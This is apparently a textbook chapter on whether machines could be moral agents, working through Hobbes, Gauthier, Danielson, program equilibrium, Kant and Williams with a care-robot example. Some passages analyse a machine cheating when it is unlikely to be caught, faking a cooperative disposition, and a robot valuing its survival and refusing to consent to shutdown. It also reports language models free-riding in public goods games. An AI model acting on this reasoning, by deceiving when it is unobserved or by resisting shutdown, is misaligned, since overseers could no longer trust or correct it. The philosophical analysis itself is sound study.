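Hobbes describes reasoning as reckoning, the adding and subtracting of the consequences of names (*Of Reason and Science*, in *Leviathan*, 1651, Standard Ebooks edition). Lawyers add laws to facts to find out what is right and wrong, and writers on politics add agreements together to find out people's duties. This description doesn't require the reckoner to be alive. Hobbes also thinks "free will" is a meaningless phrase, because the only freedom he recognises is the absence of obstacles. Johnson's objection that computers lack the freedom behind human intentions would not have persuaded him, since he thought humans lacked it too.

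Scholars disagree about how reckoning could tell anyone what to do. Course notes from Pomona College contrast an instrumental reading, on which reason finds the means to what we want, with a definitional one, on which it only traces the logical relations among defined terms. The notes support the definitional reading by pointing out that Hobbes's chapter on reckoning contains no example of reasoning that ends in action. But when Hobbes discusses promises, he uses "against reason" to mean against one's own benefit, which fits the instrumental reading better.

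A law of nature, for Hobbes, is a general rule that forbids us to destroy our lives or the means of preserving them. He derives the first three such laws in *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts* and the chapter after it, *Of Other Laws of Nature*, roughly as follows:

1. Without a government, everyone has a right to use anything that helps to keep them alive, including other people's bodies.
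2. As long as everyone keeps this right, nobody is safe, however strong or clever.
3. So we should seek peace where there is hope of getting it, and defend ourselves by any means where there isn't.
4. Peace requires people to give up their right to everything. Each of us should be willing to do this if others are, and should keep only as much liberty against others as we would allow them against us.
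5. People give up rights by making agreements, and these are empty words if nobody keeps them. So we should keep the agreements we make.

Hobbes also derives laws against ingratitude, cruelty, arrogance and biased judgment, and sums them up in the rule that we should not do to others what we would not want done to us. He says these are strictly laws only if we think of them as God's commands. In themselves they are "theorems" about what keeps us alive. They therefore resemble the hypothetical imperatives that Foot discussed, except that Hobbes thinks everyone has the relevant end, which is to stay alive.

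The laws always oblige us to want peace, but they oblige us to act on them only when we have enough assurance that others will do the same. Someone who keeps every promise where nobody else does makes himself prey to others, which defeats the purpose of the laws.

### The Foole

Hobbes imagines a critic, whom he calls the Foole, who thinks there is no such thing as justice. The Foole accepts that people make agreements and that breaking them is called "injustice". But if everyone is responsible for their own survival and contentment, he cannot see why it is unreasonable for someone to break an agreement when doing so benefits them. He is thinking especially of cases where the gain would put that person beyond other people's power, such as seizing a kingdom.

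Hobbes first sets aside agreements where neither side can trust the other to perform and no government exists to make them. Such agreements are void, so there is nothing to break. The question of whether to keep an agreement arises when a power exists to enforce it or when the other side has already done its part. Ruth has done her part if she answered all the robot's questions that afternoon in return for help with the phone call.

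He then gives two replies. First, a reckless act does not become reasonable because it happens to turn out well. If the Foole could foresee that cheating would tend to destroy him, he was unwise to cheat, even if he ended up with the kingdom. Second, nobody can survive alone, so everyone needs allies. A person who breaks agreements and thinks it reasonable to do so can join or stay in a society only if its members don't notice what he is like, and he can't reasonably stake his life on their mistakes.

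This is persuasive when other people are likely to find out and exclusion means death. It is much weaker for a small, secret breach. Suppose the robot would gain 1 by cheating and lose 100 if discovered. Cheating then has a positive expected value if the chance of discovery is below 1%, and it may well be lower if Ruth will have forgotten the promise and nobody keeps a log. The Foole doesn't have to announce that he breaks promises when it suits him, and he can break them only when he is unlikely to be caught.

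A defender of Hobbes can answer that people are bad at estimating their chances of being caught, especially when they are tempted, so they do better by never cheating than by judging each case. This is probably true of most people. But it makes honesty depend on the limits of our judgment, so a machine that could predict more accurately whether it would be caught would have less reason to be honest.

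Hobbes's main solution is a government, or sovereign, strong enough to make the punishment for breaking an agreement outweigh the benefit. In the prisoner's dilemma set out earlier, defecting gains a player 1/3. If the sovereign catches a defector with probability d and imposes a penalty F, cooperation is the better choice when dF is greater than 1/3. A sovereign who catches half of all defectors must therefore impose a penalty of more than 2/3.

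### Gauthier's condition

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that self-interested agents could cooperate without a sovereign. He wanted to defend morality as a rational and impartial constraint on the pursuit of one's own interest. Economists usually identify rationality with maximizing one's own utility, so he had to explain how constraining that pursuit could be rational.

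Gauthier asks which of two dispositions a self-interested agent would choose. A straightforward maximizer picks whatever act is best for it at the time, so it always defects in a single prisoner's dilemma. A constrained maximizer cooperates with those it expects to cooperate and defects against everyone else.

Suppose a lone defector gets 1 and its victim gets 0, while each player gets c from mutual cooperation and n from mutual defection, with 1 > c > n > 0. A share r of the population are constrained maximizers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p. When a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward maximizer, it mistakes the other for a cooperator and gets 0 with probability q. In all other cases both players defect and get n.

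A constrained maximizer meets another of its kind with probability r, and this is worth n + p(c − n). It meets a straightforward maximizer with probability 1 − r, and this is worth n − qn. Its expected utility is therefore

EU(constrained) = n + rp(c − n) − (1 − r)qn

A straightforward maximizer gets more than n only when it exploits someone, which gives

EU(straightforward) = n + rq(1 − n)

Constraint pays if the first quantity is greater than the second. Subtracting n from both and dividing by rq(c − n) gives Gauthier's condition:

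p/q > (1 − n)/(c − n) + (1 − r)n/(r(c − n))

The left side measures how well constrained maximizers tell friends from defectors. The first term on the right compares the gain from exploiting someone with the gain from cooperating. The second represents constrained maximizers' losses to defectors and grows as constrained maximizers become rarer.

With c = 2/3 and n = 1/3, the right side simplifies to 1 + 1/r. If half the population are constrained maximizers, p/q must exceed 3. If only a tenth are, it must exceed 11, and even if nearly everyone is, it must exceed 2. Suppose r is 1/2 and p is 0.8. If q is 0.2, constrained maximizers expect about 0.43 and straightforward maximizers 0.40. If q rises to 0.3, constrained maximizers expect about 0.42 and straightforward maximizers 0.43. Constrained maximizers never do better if p and q are equal, because the first term on the right of the general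 inequality is always greater than 1.

Gauthier had earlier argued that constrained maximizers must do better because they have some chance of cooperating and straightforward maximizers have none. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) points out that this chance must be high enough to make up for occasional exploitation. It gives a simpler test: the probability of detecting a straightforward maximizer, multiplied by the value of cooperation, must exceed the value of mutual defection. With the payoffs above, the probability must be greater than 1/2. The paper also argues that everyone's ability to detect dispositions must be common knowledge, so that all the players know about it, know that the others know, and so on.

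### Whether constraint is rational

Even if Gauthier's condition holds, it follows only that having the disposition benefits the agent. When the other player has already cooperated, the constrained maximizer could still gain by defecting. Gauthier thinks an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that was rational to choose. Many decision theorists disagree, and they can point to an example in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). An armed robber threatens to hurt your children unless you open the safe, and you take a drug that makes you temporarily irrational, so that his threats no longer work. Taking the drug is rational even though what you do under its influence is irrational.

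The dispute may matter less for machines. *A Multi-Stage Game Model* objects that Gauthier never specifies how people could adopt a disposition that limits their later choices. An engineer can write such a disposition into a program. The program would then cooperate reliably, though we could still debate whether its cooperation is rational.

Franssen (1994) objects in *Constrained maximization reconsidered* that Gauthier's argument seems to apply only to a single chooser entering a population of simple rule-followers, because it treats the share r as fixed. If everyone is choosing a disposition, r depends on their choices. With the payoffs above and p/q = 4, constraint does better if r is more than 1/3 and worse if it is less. A population that starts above 1/3 would tend to become more constrained, and one that starts below it would tend to lose its cooperators. Both outcomes are self-sustaining,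 so self-interest alone doesn't give the agents a way to get from the bad one to the good one.

Franssen adds the possibility that only one of two constrained maximizers misreads the other, and so defects by mistake while the other cooperates. This is bad for the one who cooperates, but with these payoffs it doesn't lower the average. The players get 1 and 0, which is more in total than if both had defected.

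Repeated dealings offer a way to cooperate without Gauthier's special disposition. *A Multi-Stage Game Model* describes a maximizer that defects only when doing so won't make others less willing to cooperate with it. The threat that sustains cooperation can be that everyone goes back to the state of nature as soon as anyone breaks the rules. If the chance of another round is always d, permanent cooperation is worth c/(1 − d), while defecting once and facing defection ever after is worth 1 + dn/(1 − d). Cooperation is at least as good when

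d ≥ (1 − c)/(1 − n)

which is 1/2 with the payoffs above. The robot sees Ruth every evening, so d is high and it has a good reason to keep its word. But if her dementia means that she cannot remember what it did, the threat disappears, and we are back with the Foole.

### Whether morality requires self-interest

One can argue that a moral agent must be Hobbesian if moral rules are terms that agents accept because everyone gains by them. An agent can be a party to such terms only if it has something to gain or lose, so anything without interests of its own would be outside morality.

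The argument is most plausible for answerability. We punish and blame people partly to influence what they do, and this works only on agents who care what happens to them. We could not influence a robot this way if it did not mind being fined, repaired or scrapped. But blame is also a demand for justification, and people can respond to that without fearing for themselves. A nurse who would willingly die for her patients can still recognise that she wronged one of them, and it would be absurd to say that she isn't answerable because she cares too little about her own benefit.

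Moral conformity doesn't need Hobbesian rationality either, as the cash machine shows, but Hobbesian rationality does explain why an agent with no benevolence might conform. *Rational Choice for Machines* (1997) distinguishes moral from non-moral reasons to be moral, and only non-moral reasons could persuade someone who does not already care about morality. The paper adds that if such reasons exist, a person who acts wrongly has also failed by the standards of reason.

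The case for Hobbesian rationality is weakest on acting for moral reasons. A robot that goes back to Ruth in order to stay in service does the right thing because doing so benefits it. Hobbes draws a similar distinction. He calls someone who avoids unjust acts out of fear merely guiltless, because apparent benefit directs his will. A just person takes care that all his actions are just and scorns to owe his contentment to fraud. Hobbes thinks such people are rare, and his argument for government doesn't rely on them. Gauthier gets a little closer to moral reasons, because a constrained maximizer doesn't recalculate when the time comes to perform. It keeps its agreement because it made one with someone who will also keep it. But its reason for being a constrained maximizer is still that it benefits from being one.

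### Agents with nothing to offer

If moral rules are terms of mutual advantage, it is unclear what protects those who can neither help nor harm anyone. Hobbes thinks we cannot make covenants with animals, because they do not understand our speech and so cannot accept a transfer of rights. He also says children have no reason until they can speak, and are called reasonable only because they will probably acquire reason later.

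Gauthier's condition leads to the same result. If the robot gains nothing from Ruth's cooperation, c is no greater than n for the robot. As c falls towards n, the right side of the condition grows without limit, so no level of skill at recognising cooperators could make restraint worthwhile. If Ruth became too ill to answer questions or complain, a purely Hobbesian robot would have no reason of its own to treat her well, although she would need good treatment more than before.

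Hobbesians have several replies. One is that anyone who mistreats Ruth may have to deal with her son or the home's inspectors, but a patient without relatives, in a home without inspectors, would lack this protection. Another is that any of us could become as frail as Ruth, so it is in our interest to support rules that protect frail people. This works quite well for humans but less well for a robot that will never have dementia, although the robot could expect newer and more capable machines to replace it and might want rules that protect obsolete ones. Finally, a Hobbesian can say that the theory covers only justice, and that kindness to the helpless belongs to another part of morality. That position is reasonable, but it gives up the claim that self-interest can generate all of morality.

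The problem is more serious if the machine is the stronger party. Hobbes's ninth law requires us to acknowledge others as our equals by nature. He argues that even if people are unequal, they think themselves equal and will make peace only on equal terms. A machine that did not need anyone's consent could ignore this argument. It would be like the Foole who has already won the kingdom, and Hobbes's reply to the Foole would not apply to it because that reply depends on everyone's need for allies. At present, owners are mostly the stronger party, because they can copy, alter and delete their systems without needing their consent.

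### Faked dispositions

Gauthier's argument assumes that people are translucent, meaning that others can detect their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly. As Koons (1994) explains it, if we are all translucent, others are more likely to take me for a constrained maximizer if I am one. This gives me a reason to become one, not merely to look like one.

This reasoning fails if agents can fake a cooperative disposition well enough. In the earlier case, p was 0.8 and q was 0.2. If straightforward maximizers learn to imitate cooperators so well that q rises to 0.4, p/q falls to 2. With the payoffs above, constrained maximizers then do no better than straightforward ones, whatever share of the population is constrained. An agent that can fake the disposition gets most of the benefits of having it and can still exploit people.

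The economist Robert Frank replied, in *Passions Within Reason* (1988), that emotions help people solve this problem. People who would feel guilty about cheating often show it in their face and voice, and such signs are hard to fake. We can't rely on similar signs from machines, because a language model can print a sincere-sounding promise whatever it will do later. But engineers can inspect a program, test it thousands of times and run it in situations that it cannot distinguish from real ones. A machine that meets an exact copy of itself also has very good evidence about the copy's disposition. Whether a machine's disposition is easier or harder to judge than a person's therefore depends a great deal on the kind of machine.

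### A nation of devils

Kant wrote in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that even a nation of devils could organise a state, as long as they were intelligent. The devils all want laws that protect them, but each is secretly inclined to exempt himself. They need a constitution that sets their selfish aims against each other, so that they behave in public as if they had no bad intentions.

Kant's remark supports the Hobbesian view as an account of moral conformity. Well-designed institutions can get decent behaviour out of agents who care only about themselves, and perhaps out of machines too. But the devils obey the law because it benefits them, and each would cheat if he found a loophole, so for Kant they lack a good will even though they have a good constitution.

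Hobbes would probably deny that anything important is missing. He says that moral philosophy is the study of what is good and evil in human society, and that we praise justice, gratitude and mercy because they are means to peaceful living. On that view, the devils would have the moral virtues if they sincerely tried to keep the peace and reliably did so. Hobbes requires an "unfeigned and constant endeavour" to keep the laws of nature, so a devil who was always looking for a loophole would fail by his standard too.

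Enforcement is also a practical difficulty, because the police and judges are devils too. Punishing someone takes effort and risk, while everyone benefits from the resulting order, so each devil would prefer that others do the punishing. A constitution could reward the officials, but then someone has to check that they earn their rewards. A society of purely self-interested agents therefore has to solve a second dilemma, about enforcement, to solve the first.

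### Machines with no stake in survival

Hobbes assumes that people want to stay alive, but the care robot may not. If it has no preference between staying in service and being scrapped, the threat of replacement gives it no reason to keep its promises. Its makers may also keep a backup, in which case destroying the robot might not end its existence.

A possible reply comes from Bostrom's 2012 paper, which argues that agents with very different final goals would have similar intermediate ones, including self-preservation, because an agent that still exists can usually do more for its goal. A robot that only wants patients to take their pills therefore has some reason to stay in service. But this is instrumental rationality, in which survival is only a means to the robot's goal. If the replacement would deliver the pills just as well, the robot loses nothing by being scrapped, and if its destruction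 would get more pills swallowed, it should prefer to be destroyed.

Designers could instead give the machine something to lose, for example by training it to value its own continued operation. It would then be easier to deter but more dangerous to switch off. Hobbes holds that a promise not to defend oneself against force is always void, because nobody can give up the right to save their own life. A Hobbesian robot could make a binding promise to make phone calls and tell the truth about pills, but not to let its owners destroy it.

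The Hobbesian could also define benefit as whatever the machine's utility function measures, instead of as survival. Gauthier's derivation would still hold, because it doesn't depend on what the payoffs represent. But Hobbesian rationality would then have no distinctive end, and would become instrumental rationality together with a theory about when agreements are good means.

### Danielson's tournament

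The philosopher Peter Danielson built agents of this kind to test by experiment whether morality can be rational. He complained that the standard theory of rational choice makes morality irrational by definition, because it defines rationality as unconstrained choice. In *Artificial Morality*, Danielson (1992) entered computer programs he called "moral robots" in a tournament of games such as the prisoner's dilemma, and they did better than their amoral competitors.

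The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains how Danielson's programs work. Each can read and run the other's code before it moves, which makes the players transparent. If one program tries to match its opponent's move and the other tries to do the opposite, they may loop forever without making a move. Even a program that implements Gauthier's rule in the obvious way may get stuck when it meets itself, because each copy waits for the other's result. Danielson found an approximation of the rule that does cooperate with itself.

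He also built a reciprocal cooperator, which cooperates only if the other player would cooperate in return but defect if it defected. It treats defectors and constrained maximizers as Gauthier's agent does, but it defects against unconditional cooperators because they would cooperate anyway. The table shows each program's payoff (0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1) against each opponent, and its average if it meets each type once.

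| | Unconditional cooperator | Unconditional defector | Constrained maximizer | Reciprocal cooperator | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Unconditional defector | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Constrained maximizer | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 7/12 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The reciprocal cooperator comes first only because it exploits the unconditional cooperator. Without unconditional cooperators, it would tie with the constrained maximizer at an average of 5/9.

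Danielson called one of his chapters "A moral monster?", which is a fair question, since most of us would think it wrong to exploit someone because they are too kind to retaliate. In defence of the reciprocal cooperator, unconditional cooperators also help defectors, whose average in this example would fall from 1/2 to 1/3 without them. Withdrawing cooperation from unconditional cooperators might push them to be more careful. But the reciprocal cooperator doesn't exploit them for that reason, and it would go on doing so if no defectors were left. If it is the most successful Hobbesian machine, this is evidence that a machine can succeed by Hobbesian standards without being moral.

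### Programs that read each other's code

In "Program Equilibrium" (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz gives a more general account of such players. Each player submits a program that receives the other's code as input. Suppose both submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Both then get c. A player who submitted a different program would face defection and get at most n, so neither has a reason to switch. Comparing two texts always ends, so the programs avoid the endless loop.

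This program is too strict, because it would defect against a program that did exactly the same thing but had one extra space in it. In "Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma" (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues replaced the comparison of texts with a search for proofs. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate. This follows from Löb's theorem, which states that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Here P is the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If P is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates and will therefore cooperate, which makes P true. The system can prove this conditional from the FairBots' code, so by Löb's theorem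 it can prove P.

As long as the proofs are sound, no defector can exploit FairBot. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everybody, and so gives up the chance to get 1 by defecting. The same paper describes PrudentBot, which cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against the unconditional cooperator. Danielson's problem therefore arises again, even though these programs have a much better method of reading their opponents.

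These results answer one objection to Gauthier. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a player has no clear reason to expect the other to carry out a conditional intention when ignoring it would bring a better outcome. A program cannot reconsider later, provided that the code others read is the code that runs. But it is far harder to prove anything about a language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, than about a few lines of logic.

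### Learning under a sovereign

Danielson and Tennenholtz's players follow fixed rules. In *Escaping the State of Nature*, a Harvard undergraduate thesis, Long (2019) asked whether machines could learn to cooperate in the way Hobbes described. He used Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the long-term reward of each action in each situation and revises the estimates by trial and error. Agents that learn this way independently often fail to cooperate when defecting brings more reward in the short term.

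Long argues that such agents resemble Hobbes's human beings because they are mechanical, determined and concerned with their own reward. He put them in a "Civilization Game" modelled on the state of nature and added three mechanisms: the agents took account of how their opponents were learning, they could vote by majority, and the vote could establish a sovereign that changed the rewards. Long reports that the modified agents learned to cooperate.

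The sovereign does much of what Hobbes wanted by making defection less profitable. But Long supplied the voting procedure and the sovereign, so the study doesn't show that self-interested learners would invent a government. It also doesn't show that they acquired a disposition to keep agreements when the sovereign isn't monitoring them, so they are closer to Kant's devils than to Gauthier's constrained maximizers.

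Long also follows the philosopher Brian Skyrms in treating the social contract as a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. In Long's version, each hunter gets 4 if both hunt the stag and 1 if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets nothing and the other gets 3. If your partner will hunt the stag with probability p, your expected payoff is 4p from hunting the stag and 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1 from hunting a hare. Hunting the stag therefore has the higher expected payoff if p is more than 1/2.

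Trusting the other player gives you sufficient reason to cooperate in a stag hunt, but no reason to in a prisoner's dilemma. If life without a government is a stag hunt, a Hobbesian agent needs only enough evidence that others will do their part in order to cooperate. Some human situations are probably stag hunts and others prisoner's dilemmas.

### Language models in social dilemmas

Experiments with language models often use a public goods game, which is a prisoner's dilemma for several players. Suppose four players have 10 points each and can contribute any number of them to a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and shares equally. You get back only half of each point you contribute, so you always do better by contributing nothing. But if everyone contributes everything, they each end up with 20 points instead of the 10 they would have if nobody contributed. A free-rider among three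 full contributors gets 25, while the contributors get 15 each.

Two research groups found that models trained to reason before answering cooperate less in such games than models that answer directly. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had models choose repeatedly between contributing to a shared project and keeping their resources. An Alignment Forum post on the paper reports that conventional models such as Llama-3.3-70B contributed over 90% of their resources and kept cooperating. Reasoning models tended to free-ride, and one model's output described free-riding as "the optimal strategy to maximize personal gain".

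*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compares models with and without explicit reasoning across six games, some about cooperation and some about punishing those who don't cooperate. The reasoning models consistently cooperated less and punished less. In repeated games, groups with more reasoning models earned less overall. We would expect Kant's devils to punish less too, since each would rather leave enforcement to someone else.

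The title refers to a 2012 finding by Rand, Greene and Nowak that people who decide quickly in a public goods game give more than people who take time to think. Li and Shirado see the same pattern in the models. But the human finding is in doubt, because a 21-laboratory replication published by Bouwmeester and colleagues in 2017 found almost no difference in giving between people told to hurry and people told to wait.

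The reasoning models look more like Hobbes's Foole, who sees the immediate gain and discounts what others will do next, than like a Hobbesian agent, who cares about its long-term benefit. If free-riding leads others to stop contributing, the free-rider may end up worse off. Discounting others' responses isn't always a mistake, though. If the players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, so they have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. Whether the free-riders reasoned badly therefore depends on what they knew about the length of the game and on how the other players responded.

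We also don't know whose benefit the models were pursuing. The points are worth nothing to a language model outside the game. The models that defected may have treated "maximize my points" as the assigned task, in which case defecting shows that they can follow instructions, not that they care about themselves. Zhou and Ackerman's finding that models didn't work harder for outcomes they preferred makes this reading more plausible. The conventional models' cooperation is equally hard to interpret. They may contribute because people praise sharing in the text they learned from, without considering what the other players will do.

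These experiments also don't show that reasoning itself lowers cooperation. A model can also reason about how others would respond, or about what would happen if everyone acted the same way, and researchers have prompted and trained some models to do so. Developers have since replaced many of the models tested, so the 90% figure, which comes from one older model, doesn't show how much a current one would contribute.

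## Acting on principles everyone could adopt (Kantian rationality)

A free-rider in a public goods game does best when everybody else contributes. A Hobbesian player has a reason to stop free-riding if the others will notice and do the same. Kant thought there was another reason, which holds even if nobody notices. Free-riding benefits the free-rider only because other people contribute, so a free-rider can't will that everyone act the same way. Kantian rationality is the capacity to govern oneself by principles because one can will them as laws for everyone.

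Kant did not limit this capacity to human beings. He writes in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that the command not to lie holds for every rational being, and that we can't derive such commands from facts about human nature. If a machine were rational in his sense, morality would bind it just as it binds us.

### Maxims and duty

A maxim is the principle on which an agent acts. Stated in full, it includes an action, its circumstances and its purpose, for example "When I am short of money, I will promise to repay a loan, knowing that I won't, in order to get the cash." Kant calls maxims subjective because they reflect a particular person's situation, including their desires and ignorance. A practical law is a principle on which every rational being ought to act.

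Two people can do the same thing on different maxims. Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone, even a child, the same price. His customers get honest service, but we can't infer that he cares about honesty, because fair prices are good for business. Kant then considers someone who helps others because it gives him joy. Kant says this person deserves praise and encouragement, but his help has no moral worth. If grief then destroys the man's sympathy and he still helps because it is his duty, Kant says his action has moral worth for the first time.

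Grief is useful in the example because it removes the other motive, so we know what moved the man to help. In a later book, *Religion within the Limits of Reason Alone* (1793), Kant says that a heart that is happy in doing its duty is a mark of genuine virtue. He isn't recommending that people help grudgingly, though many readers find his view cold.

Kant defines duty as the necessity of acting from respect for the law. Respect is a feeling, but it comes from recognising that a law binds you, not from liking or fearing anything. It includes the awareness that the law takes priority over your self-love. If the care robot acted from respect, it would go back to Ruth because it had promised to and saw that it must keep its word, whether or not it liked her.

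### Imperatives and autonomy

An imperative states what an agent ought to do but might not do. Hypothetical imperatives depend on the agent's ends. Some are rules of skill, and Kant remarks that a doctor's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's for killing someone are equally good as instructions. Others are advice about how to be happy, an end that Kant thinks all human beings have. This advice is never certain, because nobody can say exactly what would make them happy. For example, wealth may bring envy, and a long life may be miserable.

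You can escape a hypothetical imperative by giving up the end it serves, but a categorical imperative applies whatever ends you happen to have. Kant argues that the content of the categorical imperative follows from this. If its authority doesn't come from any particular end, a maxim has nothing left to conform to except the general form of a law. So the command is to act only on maxims that you can at the same time will as universal laws.

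This step is too quick, because a rational egoist could agree to follow whatever laws hold for everyone but think the only such law is that each person should pursue their own interests. Kant needs a further argument against the egoist, which his idea of autonomy is meant to provide.

Kant thinks earlier moral philosophers failed because they saw that duty subjects people to laws, but not that these laws must be their own. If a law comes from somewhere else, people need an incentive to obey it, such as a reward or the fear of disgrace, and the imperative becomes hypothetical. Autonomy is being bound by a law of one's own reason. Under heteronomy, its opposite, something the agent wants determines the law. Someone who thinks "I ought not to lie, if I want to keep my good name" is heteronomous even if they never lie.

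Engineers call a robot "autonomous" if it operates without outside control, as a robot vacuum cleaner does. Kantian autonomy instead requires an agent to give itself a law that it can will for every rational being, so neither the vacuum cleaner nor an agent that did whatever it liked would be autonomous in this sense.

### The two universal-law tests

We test a maxim by imagining that everyone acts on it as if by a law of nature. Some maxims lead to a contradiction in conception, which means we can't conceive of them as universal laws without contradiction. If everyone who needed money made false promises to repay, nobody would believe such promises, so nobody could get money by making them. The universal law would destroy the practice of promising that the borrower's plan depends on.

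The robot's case is slightly different because the robot meant to keep its promise when it made it. If it stayed away, its maxim would be "When keeping a promise would spoil my record, I will break it to protect the record." But if everyone broke promises when keeping them was inconvenient, "I promise" would mean little more than "I will if it suits me", and Ruth would have no reason to wait for the call. The maxim therefore seems to fail for much the same reason.

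We can conceive of other maxims as universal laws but can't will that they become laws. This is a contradiction in the will. Kant's best-known example is a man who is doing well and decides never to help anyone. Slightly filled out, the argument is this:

1. The maxim is "When someone needs help that I could easily give, I will not give it, so that I can keep my time and money for myself."
2. Imagine a world in which everyone acts on this maxim.
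3. Such a world is possible. Kant even thinks people might do better in it than in one where they chatter about sympathy and cheat each other when they can. The maxim therefore passes the first test.
4. But I have ends of my own, and I may be unable to reach some of them without help. If I will an end, I must also will the indispensable means to it, so I must will that help be available when I need it.
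5. If I willed the maxim as a universal law, I would also be willing that help not be available. I can't consistently will both, so I may not act on the maxim.

The fourth step uses the universal law only to check whether I am making an exception for myself. This can look like Hobbesian self-interest, but the argument doesn't predict that other people will stop helping me if I refuse to help them, since they may never find out. Kant observes that when we do wrong, we usually want everyone else to keep following the rule while we break it just this once.

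Kant objects to the Golden Rule, the rule that we should treat others as we would like them to treat us, that many people would gladly agree to get no help if it excused them from giving any. These people seem to be a problem for his own test too. The philosopher Barbara Herman replied in "Mutual Aid and Respect for Persons" (1984) that human agents cannot give up certain ends, because they need them to remain agents at all. Someone who says they will accept the risk of going without help is treating these ends as optional. Her reply seems right about food and rescue from drowning, but it supports a narrower duty to help than most people believe in.

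Herman's reply also depends on facts about human beings. The care robot needs electricity and repairs, so in willing a world without help, it too would be giving up something it needs. But a machine that could maintain itself, or that didn't mind failing, might will such a world without contradiction. The test would then give it no reason to help Ruth, leaving it in the same position as the Hobbesian robot.

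Kant also derives the duty to help from another version of the categorical imperative, which commands us to treat humanity, in ourselves and others, always as an end and never merely as a means. He says this requires making other people's ends our own as far as possible. A machine with no needs would still have this reason to help.

The two tests produce different kinds of duty. Duties that rest on a contradiction in conception are strict, so we may not make exceptions to get what we want. A contradiction in the will produces only wide duties, which require us to help people sometimes but let us choose whom to help and how much. The robot's duty to keep its promise would be strict, and its duty to stop and chat with a lonely patient would be wide.

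### The argument that morality requires this capacity

- **Premise 1.** Moral demands bind an agent whatever it happens to want.
- **Premise 2.** Moral demands bind an agent only if it can act on them, which means complying because they are demands.
- **Premise 3.** Means-end reasoning and self-interest can't give an agent the capacity to act on demands that bind it whatever it wants.
- **Conclusion.** An agent that is subject to moral demands must have some further rational capacity.

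If its premises are true, the argument rules out purely instrumental and Hobbesian machines as moral agents, but it doesn't show that every moral agent needs Kantian rationality. An Aristotelian could accept all three premises and say that the further capacity is the ability to recognise what is valuable. Kant would reply that an agent whose will is guided by some valuable object is still heteronomous, but Aristotelians would dispute this.

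### Williams on internal reasons

Premise 1 fits how we talk. We don't excuse someone for breaking a promise just because they say they never cared about keeping promises. But as Foot's comparison with etiquette showed, a rule can apply to people who don't care about it without giving them a reason to follow it. Premise 1 therefore has to mean that moral demands give reasons to everyone they bind.

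The English philosopher Bernard Williams denied that anything could do this. In *Internal and external reasons* (1979), he argued that a person's reasons must be relative to their "subjective motivational set", which includes desires, but also loyalties, projects, emotional habits and ways of evaluating things. A person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from this set could lead them to decide to do it. Such reasons are internal, and any others would be external.

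Deliberation can correct mistakes. If you want a gin and tonic but the bottle you think is gin contains petrol, you have no reason to mix it with tonic. Deliberation can also produce new motives, as when you vividly imagine what something would be like. But it must start from something that already motivates you. In an example Williams takes from Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family of soldiers insist that he has a reason to join the army. Owen hates everything about military life, and if nothing that already motivates him could lead him to enlist, then on Williams's view his family are wrong.

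The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)* (1998) contrasts this with Kant's view that knowing something is right is enough to give you a reason to do it. If Williams is correct, someone with no motivation that morality could appeal to has no reason to keep a promise. We can call them selfish or cruel, but we can't say they are ignoring a reason they have. *Internal Reasons and the Limits of Philosophy* (Wilson, 2016) defends this position with qualifications and treats it as central to Williams's criticism of moral theory.

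Kantians can accept Williams's condition that reasons must be reachable by sound deliberation. If sound deliberation includes asking whether you could will your maxim as a universal law, then anyone who can deliberate can reach moral reasons, whatever else is in their motivational set, and the condition does not count against Kant. Korsgaard has argued along these lines.

Kant also makes the more psychological claim that even the most wicked scoundrel, if he is used to reasoning, wishes he were better when someone shows him examples of honesty and kindness. If this is true, everyone has a motive from which moral deliberation can start. But it may not be true of everyone, and because it is a claim about people, we can't infer from it what a machine would wish.

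So the dispute depends on whether the universal-law test is part of rational deliberation, as drawing valid conclusions is. Williams has not ruled this out, but Kantians still need to argue for it. They should also make sure they are answering his actual argument, since *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* argues that philosophers have widely misunderstood it and offers a reading that avoids the usual objections.

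### Acting on a demand and merely complying

Premise 2 is a version of the principle that "ought" implies "can". Kant relies on it when he says that if the moral law commands us to become better people, we must be able to. But we might ask why an agent must be able to comply *because* of the demand. Tax law, for example, binds people who pay only because they fear the inspectors. Perhaps morality could also bind an agent that can do the right thing, but never because morality demands it.

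Kantians reply that such an agent can comply only when its other reasons happen to favor the right act. Kant calls conformity to the moral law from other motives "contingent and precarious". If Kant's shopkeeper could respond only to profit, he couldn't charge a fair price once overcharging became more profitable. A demand that applied to him regardless of what he wanted would then require something he couldn't do.

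A state can deal with this difficulty by raising the penalties, as Hobbes's sovereign does. But morality also applies where nobody can impose a penalty, as when Ruth has forgotten the promise and there is no log. The tax example therefore doesn't refute the premise if being moral means acting for moral reasons or, probably, if it means being answerable. If it means only conformity, good enforcement is enough, as with Kant's nation of devils.

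### A robot that wants to do right

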